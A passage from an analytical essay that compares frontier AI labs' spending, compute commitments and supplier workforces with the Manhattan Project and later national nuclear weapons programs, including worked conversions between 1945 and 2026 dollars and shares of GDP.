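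Anthropic's first amended prospectus, in November, listed $895.4 billion in commitments. This figure covers all purchases and leases, including some agreements signed after September, but excludes compute for which Anthropic has promised no fixed amount. Anthropic expects that compute to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Including it would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

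Some of this money may never be paid. Tully reports that 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. The November total includes $213.8 billion in agreements that can be cancelled or that depend on conditions not yet met. Excluding those leaves about $682 billion. The two results are not directly comparable because they cover different contracts and classify them differently.

The terms vary a good deal. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered. The SpaceX contracts bind Anthropic the least. Either side can end the first agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the two SpaceX agreements at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. Once the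 notice periods apply in 2027, Anthropic will be committed to only about three months' fees at any time, or $9.3 billion, on a contract reported in headlines as worth $120.5 billion.

### How many people work for the suppliers

The companies that make AI hardware employ several hundred thousand people. The figures below come from the companies' reports for 2024 or the nearest financial year, except Samsung's, which is a press estimate. Most of these companies have grown since.

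| Company | What it supplies | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip design | about 36,000 |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | about 84,000 |
| ASML | Machines that print circuits on chips | about 44,000 |
| SK hynix | Memory | about 32,000 in South Korea |
| Micron | Memory | about 48,000 |
| Samsung's chip division | Memory and other chips | more than 70,000 |

These six add up to more than 300,000 people, two and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak, but most of them were not working on AI. TSMC also makes chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers, and AI accelerators brought in about 15% of its revenue in 2024. If its staff were divided the same way as its revenue, about 12,600 of them were making AI chips for the whole world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that share of the 12,600 is 1,300 to 1,900 people.

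Data centres need far more workers during construction than afterwards. More than 6,000 people were working in the autumn of 2025 at the campus in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe is building for Oracle and OpenAI. The US Census Bureau counted about 500,000 data-centre employees in the country in 2023, but most worked on ordinary computing, such as websites and payroll systems.

Data labellers write and grade examples that labs use to train models. Their numbers look very large because labelling companies count everyone who has signed up. Scale AI's platform had about 240,000 people by 2023, many of whom worked only occasionally. Mercor, which hires specialists such as doctors and lawyers, reported in late 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them $1.5 million a day, at an average of $85 an hour. That pays for about 6.4 million hours a year, or the work of about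 3,200 full-time people, roughly a ninth of the headcount. Several labs share these contractors.

### An estimate for one lab

The estimate below illustrates how many of its suppliers' workers one lab might use. It starts from Anthropic's compute bill, which ran at about $25 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026, and splits it among the stages of the supply chain according to the value each adds. A company's value added is its revenue minus what it pays other companies for goods and services, so it covers the company's own wages, profit, interest and wear on equipment. Dividing each stage's value added by the amount one worker there typically adds in a year gives the number of workers.

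| Stage | Value added | Value added per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | $6.25 billion | $500,000 to $1.25 million | 5,000 to 12,500 |
| Chip design | $7.5 billion | $1.5 million to $3 million | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | $1.5 billion | $500,000 to $1 million | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| Memory | $2 billion | $400,000 to $800,000 | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Chipmaking machines and materials | $0.75 billion | $250,000 to $500,000 | 1,500 to 3,000 |
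| Server assembly and other parts | $3.25 billion | $50,000 to $200,000 | 16,250 to 65,000 |
| Data-centre construction | $2 billion | $100,000 to $200,000 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Electricity and fuel | $1.75 billion | $500,000 to $1 million | 1,750 to 3,500 |
| Total | $25 billion | | 41,000 to 117,000 |

The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Cloud companies keep a quarter of the bill as their own value added, and the rest pays for hardware, buildings and electricity.
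- Hardware takes 80% of that rest. Berg and Ho use this share for the cost of owning AI hardware, and Tully gives a similar one for the cost of a data centre.
- Chip designers add half the value of the hardware. This is reasonable for Nvidia, which has very high profit margins, but may be too much for the Google and Amazon chips that Anthropic also uses.
- The other divisions between stages are guesses. The electricity figure would run about 3 gigawatts all year at $67 per megawatt-hour.
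- The amounts per worker are rough ranges for each industry, and AI work is as productive as the industry's other work.
- Anthropic's own staff and its data labellers are left out.

On these assumptions, a year of Anthropic's computing takes 41,000 to 117,000 person-years of suppliers' labor, or 8 to 22 times the number of people Anthropic employs. The range is wide mainly because, in server assembly and parts, a worker in a highly automated American factory may add several times as much value as one on an Asian assembly line. Chip design companies receive 30% of the money but employ only about 5% of the workers, because so much of Nvidia's value added is profit.

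Using the suppliers' revenue instead would count the same money several times. The cloud companies receive $25 billion and pay $15 billion of it to server makers. The server makers pass $11.75 billion on to chip designers, who pay $4.25 billion of that to chip and memory manufacturers. The revenue of all the stages adds up to about $60 billion, although Anthropic paid only $25 billion. Dividing the $60 billion by value added per worker would more than double the estimate.

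Some of these workers support Anthropic's customers and not its research. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, or 27% of the compute bill. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also reports that less than a third of the compute went to customers. (Kahn gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing, but this exceeds the entire compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs.) If 70% of the compute is for development, so are 29,000 to 82,000 of the person-years. Anthropic would then be spending about $17.5 billion a year on development compute, compared with $12.5 billion under an even split. The higher figure is close to what the Manhattan Project spent in its busiest year.

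### The same test for the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project also bought a great deal from outside suppliers. Its contractors had worked about 227,000 person-years by the end of August 1945, when spending had reached $1.75 billion. If pay averaged $2,500 to $3,500 per person-year, wages came to $570 million to $790 million. The rest, roughly $1 billion, went mostly on equipment, materials and services. The average American worker then added roughly $3,000 to $4,500 of value a year, so this spending paid for another 210,000 to 400,000 person-years at suppliers.

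This supports the Veterans Breakfast Club's guess that suppliers' workers outnumbered the direct staff, though not by a wide margin. The Manhattan Project had one to two suppliers' workers for each of its own, while Anthropic has 8 to 22. If the wartime ratio held throughout, 230,000 to 325,000 people, including suppliers' workers, worked on the project at any one time in the last nine months of 1944. That is well above the estimate for Anthropic, even though Anthropic spends more.

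However, rent spreads the cost of a chip or a building over several years, while the army's figures count construction workers in the months they worked. A fast-growing lab's current rent therefore greatly understates how many people are building its future capacity. Parekh reports that Anthropic's computing capacity is set to grow from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 gigawatts in 2027. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a fairly low estimate, the extra 4.5 gigawatts would cost $135 billion to build and equip. With the same amounts per worker as before, that would take between 270,000 and 800,000 person-years, about as many as the Manhattan Project used in a year or more. This second estimate is even rougher than the first, because it relies on a plan that could slip and doesn't account for how far shortages have pushed up prices. By this estimate, though, Anthropic's suppliers could already be employing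 as many people on its behalf as the Manhattan Project did.

The Manhattan Project's accounts also leave out things that it borrowed or that already existed. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the army about 14,700 tons of silver to carry current in Y-12's magnets. At the 71 cents an ounce the Treasury then paid American mines, the silver was worth about $300 million, a sixth of the project's recorded cost. The army eventually returned nearly all of it, so the real cost was having the silver tied up. At 2% interest for three years, that was $18 million, or 1% of the recorded cost.

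AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. A lab that leases them for five years uses up most of that value, so its costs should include the full rent.

The uranium came from mines in the Congo, Canada and the United States, according to the National Park Service. The army paid for the ore but didn't have to find the deposits or open the main mine. It also hired companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide, which had spent decades learning to design and run chemical plants. A full account of the effort behind the bomb would include some of that experience, just as a full account of a frontier model would include some of the decades of work behind TSMC's factories. There is no sensible way to measure this earlier work, but both projects would have been much larger without it.

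### Electricity on both sides

Electricity allows a more direct comparison, since a megawatt is the same in 1945 and 2026. Demand at Oak Ridge peaked at around 300 megawatts in the late summer of 1945, or about 1% of what the United States generated. Popular histories sometimes wrongly put the share at a seventh, which would have been more than 4 gigawatts. Hanford needed less power, mainly to pump river water through its reactors, but the army still chose the site partly for its hydroelectric supply.

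Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would be about 17 times Oak Ridge's peak. American power plants now produce roughly 500 gigawatts on average, so if all that capacity were in the United States and ran constantly, it would use about 1% of the country's electricity, about the same share as Oak Ridge did. Parekh's figure for Anthropic in 2028, more than 15 gigawatts, would be about 3% of current output.

Berg and Ho estimated that a national AI project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought new gas plants could supply it for only about $8 billion, compared with the $122 billion or more the project would spend each year. Electricity would affect the schedule more than the budget, because large power plants have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think a government could shorten the wait by giving its own orders priority, as the army did for the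 atomic bomb.

Both projects relied on power systems that others had built. Much of Oak Ridge's electricity came from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility that had been building dams since the 1930s, though the army also built its own power station for K-25. Similarly, some of the data centres Anthropic plans to use will have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel.

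### The case for counting suppliers

A measure of how much of a society's labor and equipment goes into frontier AI should include the labs' suppliers. An electrician wiring a data centre is unavailable to wire a hospital, whether a lab or a supplier employs them. A government deciding whether its economy could support a frontier lab also needs to know how many electricians, transformers and power stations the lab would use.

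Counting suppliers also makes the comparison less dependent on how companies organise themselves. xAI built its own data centres while Anthropic rented, and Anthropic now gets part of its computing from the data centres xAI built, which belong to SpaceX. If suppliers were left out, this would appear as a large difference in headcount between the two labs.

One objection to counting suppliers is that supply chains never end, extending even to the farmers who grow food for Nvidia's engineers. Measuring value added solves much of this problem, because the shares of all the stages cannot add up to more than the lab paid. But the estimates for both the labs and the Manhattan Project leave out anything these organizations did not pay for, such as public roads or the universities that trained their engineers.

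### The case for leaving suppliers out

The comparison should leave out suppliers when the question is how much one organisation has to manage. General Groves's staff had to find workers for Hanford, house them, feed them and persuade them not to leave. Anthropic does none of this for the electricians who build its data centres. It does have to negotiate contracts and fit its software to the machines, and Forlini reports that its system for dividing jobs among four kinds of chip took years to build, but several thousand people can do this work.

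Even armies normally buy their advanced technology. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok made this point in reply to Aschenbrenner, who expected the US government to take over frontier AI much as it had run the bomb project. Tabarrok argued that nuclear weapons were an exception because the government directly oversaw so much of their supply chain. Electricity, computing and jet engines also matter enormously in war, but private companies supply most of them, and governments keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. If AI is a general input like electricity, governments can buy it and protect only their own uses of it.

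Aschenbrenner's case is stronger if a single AI system can do most of what a military needs. A stolen model would then be more like a finished weapon than a supply of electricity, so the government would have a reason to control the lab. But it could still buy the lab's chips from Nvidia, whereas the army had to make its own fissile material because nobody sold any.

The argument for leaving suppliers out holds only if they keep selling to the labs, and Anthropic is not sure they will. Forlini reports that its prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it and could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic has repeatedly had too few chips to meet customer demand. In the third quarter of 2026 it had to buy short-term capacity at high prices, and SpaceX, which makes its own AI models, can stop supplying it on 90 days' notice.

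Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's plan for dedicated data centres, the first of which opened in 2026. Anthropic leases the chips itself and chooses them after committing to the building, so it can use whichever chips are available when the building is ready.

More control brings Anthropic some of the risks of ownership. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power and building contracts run for 20 years, while the Broadcom chip leases run for five. If demand for Claude falls, Anthropic will still owe money for power it no longer needs. Fuel costs have no cap, and Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power purchases. The new approach, which Tully calls highly capital-intensive, brings Anthropic a little closer to the army's position, though still without most of the staff.

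### When suppliers are not allowed to sell

Export controls can prevent a lab from buying the chips it needs. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China. The US government has changed its rules several times and sometimes permitted sales of weaker chips, but no Chinese lab can count on being able to buy the chips that Anthropic rents.

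A country in that position has to organise the production of what others buy, so counting only a share of the suppliers' workers would greatly underestimate the staff it needs. A lab's share of TSMC's workforce may be only two or three thousand people, but that many people could not set up a factory for advanced chips without the whole company's knowledge and machines from firms such as ASML, which itself depends on thousands of suppliers. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has about 19,000 employees and is still years behind TSMC. Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, had about 208,000 employees at the end of 2024, although most of them work on phones, networks and other products.

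Building frontier AI looks much more like the Manhattan Project for a country that cannot buy AI chips. The US Army could not buy enriched uranium, so it built three kinds of enrichment plant without knowing which would work. A government without access to AI chips would similarly have to pay for chip designers, factories and toolmakers, probably trying several approaches at once, before its few hundred AI researchers had enough chips to work with.

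Few buyers are completely cut off from chips. A Chinese lab may still be able to rent them in another country, use ones it bought before the rules changed, or buy smuggled ones at a higher price. DeepSeek built V3 on chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet the American export rules of the time. Each of these options lets a small lab stay small for longer, but a government can close some of them at short notice, and a national program that has to last ten years can't safely depend on any of them.

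## How to put 1945 dollars and 2026 dollars on one scale

Adjusted for consumer prices, the Manhattan Project's $1.89 billion is about $35 billion, less than Anthropic now spends in a year. Another common conversion, which is also correct but measures something different, gives $274 billion.

### Three conversions

A consumer price index tracks the cost of what households buy, such as food, rent and fuel. Converting the project's budget with it shows how much household spending that money would have covered. The American index averaged 18.0 in 1945 and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), stood at 337.511 in October 2026.

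The GDP price index covers everything a country produces, including machinery, buildings and government services. Converting with it shows how much of that output the money would have bought, which suits a project that paid for factories. The index was 9.12 in 1945, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*, and 131.783 in the first quarter of 2026. GDP growth before and after adjusting for inflation implies that the index had reached about 134.4 by the third quarter.

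Measuring spending as a share of GDP avoids the need to adjust for prices and shows the burden on the country. US GDP was $228.0 billion in 1945, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product*. *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page on the data site Equibles, gives an annual rate of $33.01 trillion for the third quarter of 2026. The bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) has since raised the growth estimate, which brings the level to about $33.06 trillion.

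| Conversion | Calculation | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | $1.8896 billion × 337.5 ÷ 18.0 | $35.4 billion |
| GDP price index | $1.8896 billion × 134.4 ÷ 9.12 | $27.8 billion |
| Share of GDP | $1.8896 billion ÷ $228.0 billion = 0.83%, applied to $33.06 trillion | $274 billion |

The last figure is so much larger because GDP is 145 times what it was in 1945, while prices are only 15 to 19 times as high.

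These calculations treat all the money as 1945 spending, but the army spent about half of it in 1944, when prices were slightly lower. Converting each year's spending separately gives $36.1 billion using consumer prices and $28.5 billion using the GDP price index, so the choice of starting year matters much less than the choice of index.

Historians have used more specialized indexes too. Wellerstein used an index of production workers' pay, because most of the work was construction, and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars. That is roughly what it would have cost to hire the same labor in 2012. A consumer price index would have given only $24 billion, since wages rose faster than prices.

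Brookings puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Converting the original cost to 1996 dollars gives $16.8 billion with consumer prices and $14.5 billion with the GDP price index, so Brookings must have used another index, perhaps one for military spending. Updating the Brookings figure to 2026 with consumer prices gives $46 billion, which is about $10 billion too high.

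### Why figures for 2023 dollars differ

Published figures for the Manhattan Project's cost in 2023 dollars range from about $27 billion to the National Park Service's "over $30 billion". Most of the gap comes from using different price indexes, and some comes from rounding $1.89 billion up to $2 billion before converting it.

| In 2023 dollars | Starting from $1.89 billion | Starting from $2 billion |
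|---|---|---|
| GDP price index | $25.4 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Consumer prices | $32.0 billion | $33.9 billion |

The $27 billion figure matches the rounded cost adjusted with the GDP price index. "Over $30 billion" loosely describes either result for consumer prices. Adjusting the $2.19 billion spent by the end of 1946 with the GDP price index can also give a figure close to $30 billion. A figure in 2023 dollars is therefore hard to check unless its author names both the index and the starting amount.

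### The whole cost and the peak year

The 0.83% in the first table is more than three years of spending divided by one year of GDP. The project did not take that large a share of the economy in any single year.

| Year | Spending | GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942, from August | $16 million | $166.0 billion | 0.01% |
| 1943 | $345 million | $203.1 billion | 0.17% |
| 1944 | $939 million | $224.4 billion | 0.42% |
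| 1945 | $610 million | $228.0 billion | 0.27% |
| 1946 | $281 million | $227.5 billion | 0.12% |

In 2026, 0.42% of GDP would be about $138 billion a year. This is the better figure to compare with a company's annual budget, since the $274 billion figure corresponds to the total cost of a multi-year project.

The Apollo program shows how much the two measures can differ. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, gives Apollo's cost as $98 billion in 2008 dollars over fourteen fiscal years and the Manhattan Project's as $22 billion over five. In the dollars of its day, Apollo's total cost was $19.4 billion, or 2.4% of GDP in 1966, the year its spending peaked. The same calculation gives about 1% for the Manhattan Project through the end of 1946. Yet each took about 0.4% of GDP in its peak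 year. Apollo cost more in total mainly because it lasted longer.

Stine also compares the programs with the federal budget. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and Apollo took 2.2%. The Manhattan Project's share was smaller because the government was also paying for a world war.

Stine names 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, which must be a mistake. Spending that year was only 0.12% of GDP, and the study's figure of 0.4% fits 1944.

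### AI spending on the same scales

Anthropic spent at a rate of about $46 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026, and the four largest technology companies plan up to $740 billion of capital expenditure for the year. The table compares both with the Manhattan Project's spending in 1944, which was $18.0 billion in 2026 dollars when adjusted by consumer prices and $14.2 billion when adjusted by the GDP price index. The 2026 shares of GDP are based on average GDP over the first three quarters, $32.5 trillion.

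| | Anthropic | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $46 billion a year | up to $740 billion |
| Compared with 1944, by consumer prices | 2.6 times | 41 times |
| Compared with 1944, by GDP price index | 3.2 times | 52 times |
| Share of GDP | 0.14% | 2.3% |
| Compared with 1944, by share of GDP | one-third | 5.4 times |

The choice of scale reverses how both Anthropic and OpenAI compare with the Manhattan Project. Anthropic's spending buys far more than the project's did in its busiest year, but is only a third as large a share of the economy. OpenAI spent at a rate of about $75 billion a year from April to September. That is more than four times the project's peak after adjusting for consumer prices, but only 0.23% of GDP, a little over half the project's peak share.

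Together, the two labs spent about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 0.43% of that quarter's GDP, compared with 0.42% for the Manhattan Project in 1944. This comparison favors the labs because it sets a single quarter against a full year. In the project's busiest month, August 1944, its spending ran at an annual rate of 0.59% of GDP.

OpenAI's total development spending since the start of 2024 is probably close to the cost of the atomic bomb after adjusting for inflation, but only about an eighth of it when each is measured as a share of GDP.

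The technology companies' combined spending exceeds the Manhattan Project's on every scale. If, as a rough estimate, frontier labs use $140 billion to $280 billion worth of what that spending buys, their part alone is 0.43% to 0.86% of GDP, or one to two times the project's peak share. But these companies also build data centres abroad and serve customers worldwide, so the United States does not bear the whole cost, whereas it did for the bomb. American GDP is used here only to compare size.

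Price-adjusted dollars are more useful to a government or company asking whether it could pay for a frontier lab, because it would have to raise the actual sum. Share of GDP is the better measure for claims that AI is a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because those claims are about the whole economy. As a share of GDP, no independent lab's spending has matched the project's, but the industry's passed it some time ago.

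### Staff as a share of the labor force

Headcounts also need to be adjusted, because the country has more workers than it had in 1944. Wellerstein compares about 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project with a population of about 140 million, which gives a little under 0.1%. The labor force is a better basis because it leaves out children and retired people. About 55 million American civilians were working or looking for work in 1944, compared with about 170 million now.

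The Manhattan Project's peak headcount of 125,310 was 0.23% of the civilian labor force, or one worker in 440. Including the armed forces in the labor force would lower the share to about 0.19%. Today, 0.23% of the civilian labor force would be about 390,000 people.

Even if all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked in the United States, they would be about one in 32,000 American workers. The Manhattan Project was 24 times as large as Anthropic by headcount, but more than 70 times as large as a share of the labor force. All the frontier labs together have perhaps 25,000 people, which is a fifth of the project's headcount but about a fifteenth of its share of the labor force.

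The choice of scale doesn't change which side is larger in any of these comparisons, but it may in one that includes suppliers. Building the capacity Anthropic plans to add in 2027 could take 270,000 to 800,000 person-years, while the Manhattan Project and its suppliers employed 230,000 to 325,000 people at any one time in late 1944. Anthropic's suppliers could therefore need more people, but the wartime workforce was 0.4% to 0.6% of the US labor force, and the same share today would be 700,000 to 1 million people. Only the top of Anthropic's range reaches that level, and many of its suppliers' workers are in Asia.

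### How much a government AI project could buy

Berg and Ho based their estimate of an "AI Manhattan Project" on two shares of GDP: 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, or $122 billion a year, and 0.8% for Apollo, or $244 billion.

Berg and Ho's share for Apollo is twice Stine's because it covers all of NASA, not just the moon program. But Stine puts NASA's total 1966 funding at $4.5 billion, only 0.55% of that year's GDP, so Berg and Ho probably used a broader measure of the agency's spending.

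The project's compute was estimated in two ways. The first estimate is based on spending the higher budget in each of three years and on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend $244 billion a year, with 80% going on hardware | $195 billion a year |
| Add up three years, with chips giving 30% more computing per dollar each year | equivalent to $779 billion at the first year's prices |
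| Multiply by 22 billion operations a second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| Run for 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations |
| Allow for chips doing 40% of their theoretical maximum | 5.9 × 10²⁸ operations |
| Double the speed by using less precise arithmetic | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

The result is proportional to the budget, so a project with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would manage about 6 × 10²⁸.

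The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion and expected companies to add about $230 billion a year. A government that took control of most of it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. With the 40% efficiency and faster arithmetic assumed in the first method, those chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations, which is closer to Berg and Ho's headline estimate.

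That headline is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the size of the largest run known in mid-2025, xAI's Grok 3. Earlier work at Epoch AI had asked whether normal growth could produce a run of about this size by 2030. Berg and Ho therefore concluded that a national project could bring it forward by about two years.

Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts for electricity demand assumes that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and that cooling and other equipment add 10% to the power the computers draw. Gas plants planned for 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts, and many of them were meant for data centres. A government could also take power from existing plants near large sites, such as those in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania. Berg and Ho therefore expected chips to run short before electricity.

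### Their assumptions against 2026 spending

Private spending on AI has already passed the $244 billion budget that Berg and Ho gave the government. If three-quarters of the four companies' $740 billion goes to AI, they are spending about $555 billion on it in 2026, which is more than twice that budget and equals 1.7% of GDP. If the government took over the companies' compute and then spent only Apollo's share of GDP, American investment in AI would fall by more than half.

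A national project would therefore have to rely more on pooling chips than on extra money. Berg and Ho estimated that, even without more spending, putting the country's compute under one organisation would give that organisation four to five times as much as the largest existing project and speed up scaling by about a year.

The chip estimate also looks attainable. The world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, so reaching 27 million in the United States two years later would require fast but not extraordinary growth. If companies kept spending $555 billion a year for three years, the first method would give a run of 2.7 × 10²⁹ operations instead of 1.2 × 10²⁹. Actual growth could be slower, because a rush of orders raises prices.

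The electricity estimate fits current costs less well. Building and equipping a gigawatt of data-centre capacity now costs at least $30 billion. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would total $732 billion, which could buy as much as 24 gigawatts, more than three times the 7.4 gigawatts Berg and Ho expected. Part of the gap may come from their assumption that the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical maximum performance. If they also reduced the power estimate to 40%, it is too low, because chips waiting for data still draw a lot of electricity. Without that reduction, their estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts.

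A demand of 18.5 to 24 gigawatts would be about 4% to 5% of average American power generation, and the gas plants planned for 2027 could not cover it. Money would be a minor problem, since 18.5 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about $20 billion at Berg and Ho's prices. Finding that much power by the end of 2027 would be much harder, especially at a single site. The largest concentrations of power Berg and Ho cite for a small region are about 10 gigawatts, so the project would probably have to spread its training run over several places.

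The training run would require the project to give nearly all its chips to one model for 100 days. Labs do not currently work that way. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its development compute for final training runs. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a run this large would first need a series of smaller trials, which take time however many chips are available. They point to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took longer to train and needed much more human effort than expected.

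A government might also start such a project in response to an event that would make it harder to complete. Berg and Ho mention a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. The US government would then have its strongest motive to spend 0.4% or 0.8% of GDP on AI, but might have few new chips to buy.

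## How large later bomb programs were

Nine states have built nuclear weapons since the Manhattan Project. Most of their programs were far smaller than the American one, though the Soviet and Chinese programs were not. The Soviet Union used several hundred thousand people, while South Africa's weapons plant never had more than about 300. Every figure depends on whether it includes the mines, enrichment plants and reactors that supplied the weapon builders.

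### The Soviet Union

Stalin ordered a full-scale program two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway quotes an American intelligence estimate that the program employed 330,000 to 460,000 people in 1950. That is roughly three times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

Most of the difference comes from uranium mining. The Soviet estimate includes 255,000 to 361,000 miners in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, whereas the American count leaves out miners in the Congo. Without miners, the Soviet program had 75,000 to 98,000 people, of whom 5,000 to 8,000 did research. The Manhattan Project had 125,310 on the same basis, so it was probably larger.

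The Soviet Union needed so many miners because it had little good ore. At its main uranium enterprise, in Central Asia, workers processed 176,000 tonnes of ore to get less than 25 tonnes of metal. Most of the uranium in the first production reactor in 1948 came from stocks found in Germany and from German and Czechoslovak mines.

American intelligence knew little about the Soviet program. In July 1948 the CIA thought a Soviet bomb was possible by mid-1950 but most likely in mid-1953, and it repeated this forecast five days before the test. Its analysts had earlier called a ten-year estimate of Soviet production "at best educated guesswork", and an estimate of how many people worked in closed towns and foreign mines deserves no more confidence.

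Prisoners did much of the work. The security ministries that ran large parts of the program supplied money, materials and workers from the Gulag, the Soviet system of labor camps, according to another CIA article. At the Central Asian enterprise, 7,210 of the 18,000 workers in 1950 were prisoners. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* quotes American intelligence papers that put about 25,000 captive soldiers and 60,000 convicts at Chelyabinsk-40, the site of the first plutonium plant. That total of 85,000 would exceed the 1950 estimate for construction in the whole country.

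The papers date the captive soldiers to 1956, which is odd because these soldiers had fought on the German side and a 1955 amnesty had freed most such prisoners. The date may be a mistake for 1946. Whichever date is right, the two estimates are hard to reconcile, and "several hundred thousand, mostly miners" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

The Soviet program's cost is also almost impossible to state in dollars, because planners set prices by decree and forced laborers' rations can't be counted as wages. The program probably used more people than a country with paid workers would have, since its managers had less reason to replace laborers with machines.

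### Britain, France and China

Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. *Independence and Deterrence*, Margaret Gowing's official history, covers this period. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on atomic energy without telling Parliament. That was $280 million to $400 million at the exchange rates of those years, or about $4 billion to $6 billion in 2026 dollars. The sum includes research at Harwell that also served civil nuclear power, but it excludes spending in the last year before the test.

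Britain therefore spent between a ninth and a sixth of what the Manhattan Project cost. It made plutonium for its first bomb in two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Almost 5,000 people worked there at the peak of construction, compared with about 44,000 at Hanford. Some of the British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb.

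France took about five years to develop and test its first bomb, from a government decision in December 1954 to a test in February 1960. Its atomic energy commission worked on both power stations and bombs, and its reactors at Marcoule produced both electricity and plutonium. Any estimate of the bomb program's cost therefore depends on how much of the reactors' cost it includes.

China's program may have cost as much as the American one. In *China Builds the Bomb*, John Lewis and Xue Litai estimate that China spent 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices between 1955 and its first test in October 1964. They convert this to $4.1 billion, or about $49 billion in 2026 dollars, compared with $35 billion for the Manhattan Project. The conversion uses an official exchange rate that may have overvalued the yuan, so the dollar figure may be too high.

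Measuring cost as a share of GDP avoids having to convert yuan to dollars. China's GDP in 1957 was about 107 billion yuan, so its whole program cost a tenth of one year's output, or a little under 1% a year for ten years. The Manhattan Project cost 0.42% of American GDP in its most expensive year. China was poor and had to build industries that the United States already had, and the Soviet Union withdrew its help partway through. No reliable count of the workforce seems to exist, partly because peasants dug uranium ore by hand during the campaigns of the late 1950s.

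### Israel and India

Israel saved money by relying on a foreign supplier. French companies began building a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s, and Israel probably had its first weapons by 1967. Shimon Peres, who arranged the deal, later wrote that private donors gave more than $40 million, about half the cost of the reactor. That implies a total of about $80 million, or roughly $0.9 billion in 2026 dollars, excluding the weapons work and the cost of running the site.

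The main source for staff numbers at Dimona is Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described the site to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. He said about 2,700 people worked there, of whom only about 150 were allowed into the underground building where the plutonium work took place. These figures are for a program with an established arsenal, so they are a poor guide to its size in the 1960s.

India's figures look smaller than any other country's. George Perkovich reports in *India's Nuclear Bomb* that no more than 75 scientists and engineers worked on the device India exploded in May 1974. The project had begun around 1967. The government put the cost at about $400,000, less than $3 million in 2026 dollars.

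Both numbers understate the size of a full bomb program. The plutonium was produced in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States, and separated in a plant that India had built for its civil program. The 75 people designed and assembled a device from material that others had already paid for. India also did not have a weapon its air force could use until many years later.

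### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its officials have described the program in unusual detail, but the record has gaps. Kelley, who inspected the sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1993, recalls in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that the agency lost most of its notes and photographs from the visits. Some were found in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

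South Africa's weapons work began in 1971, when the minister of mines allowed the Atomic Energy Board, a civilian agency, to study nuclear explosives for mining and construction. Only three engineers worked on the study at first, according to Enger's *South Africa's nuclear weapons programme* (2008). The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) estimates that an average of 70 people worked on the explosives between 1971 and 1980. They belonged to nine groups covering subjects such as reactor physics, electronics and metallurgy.

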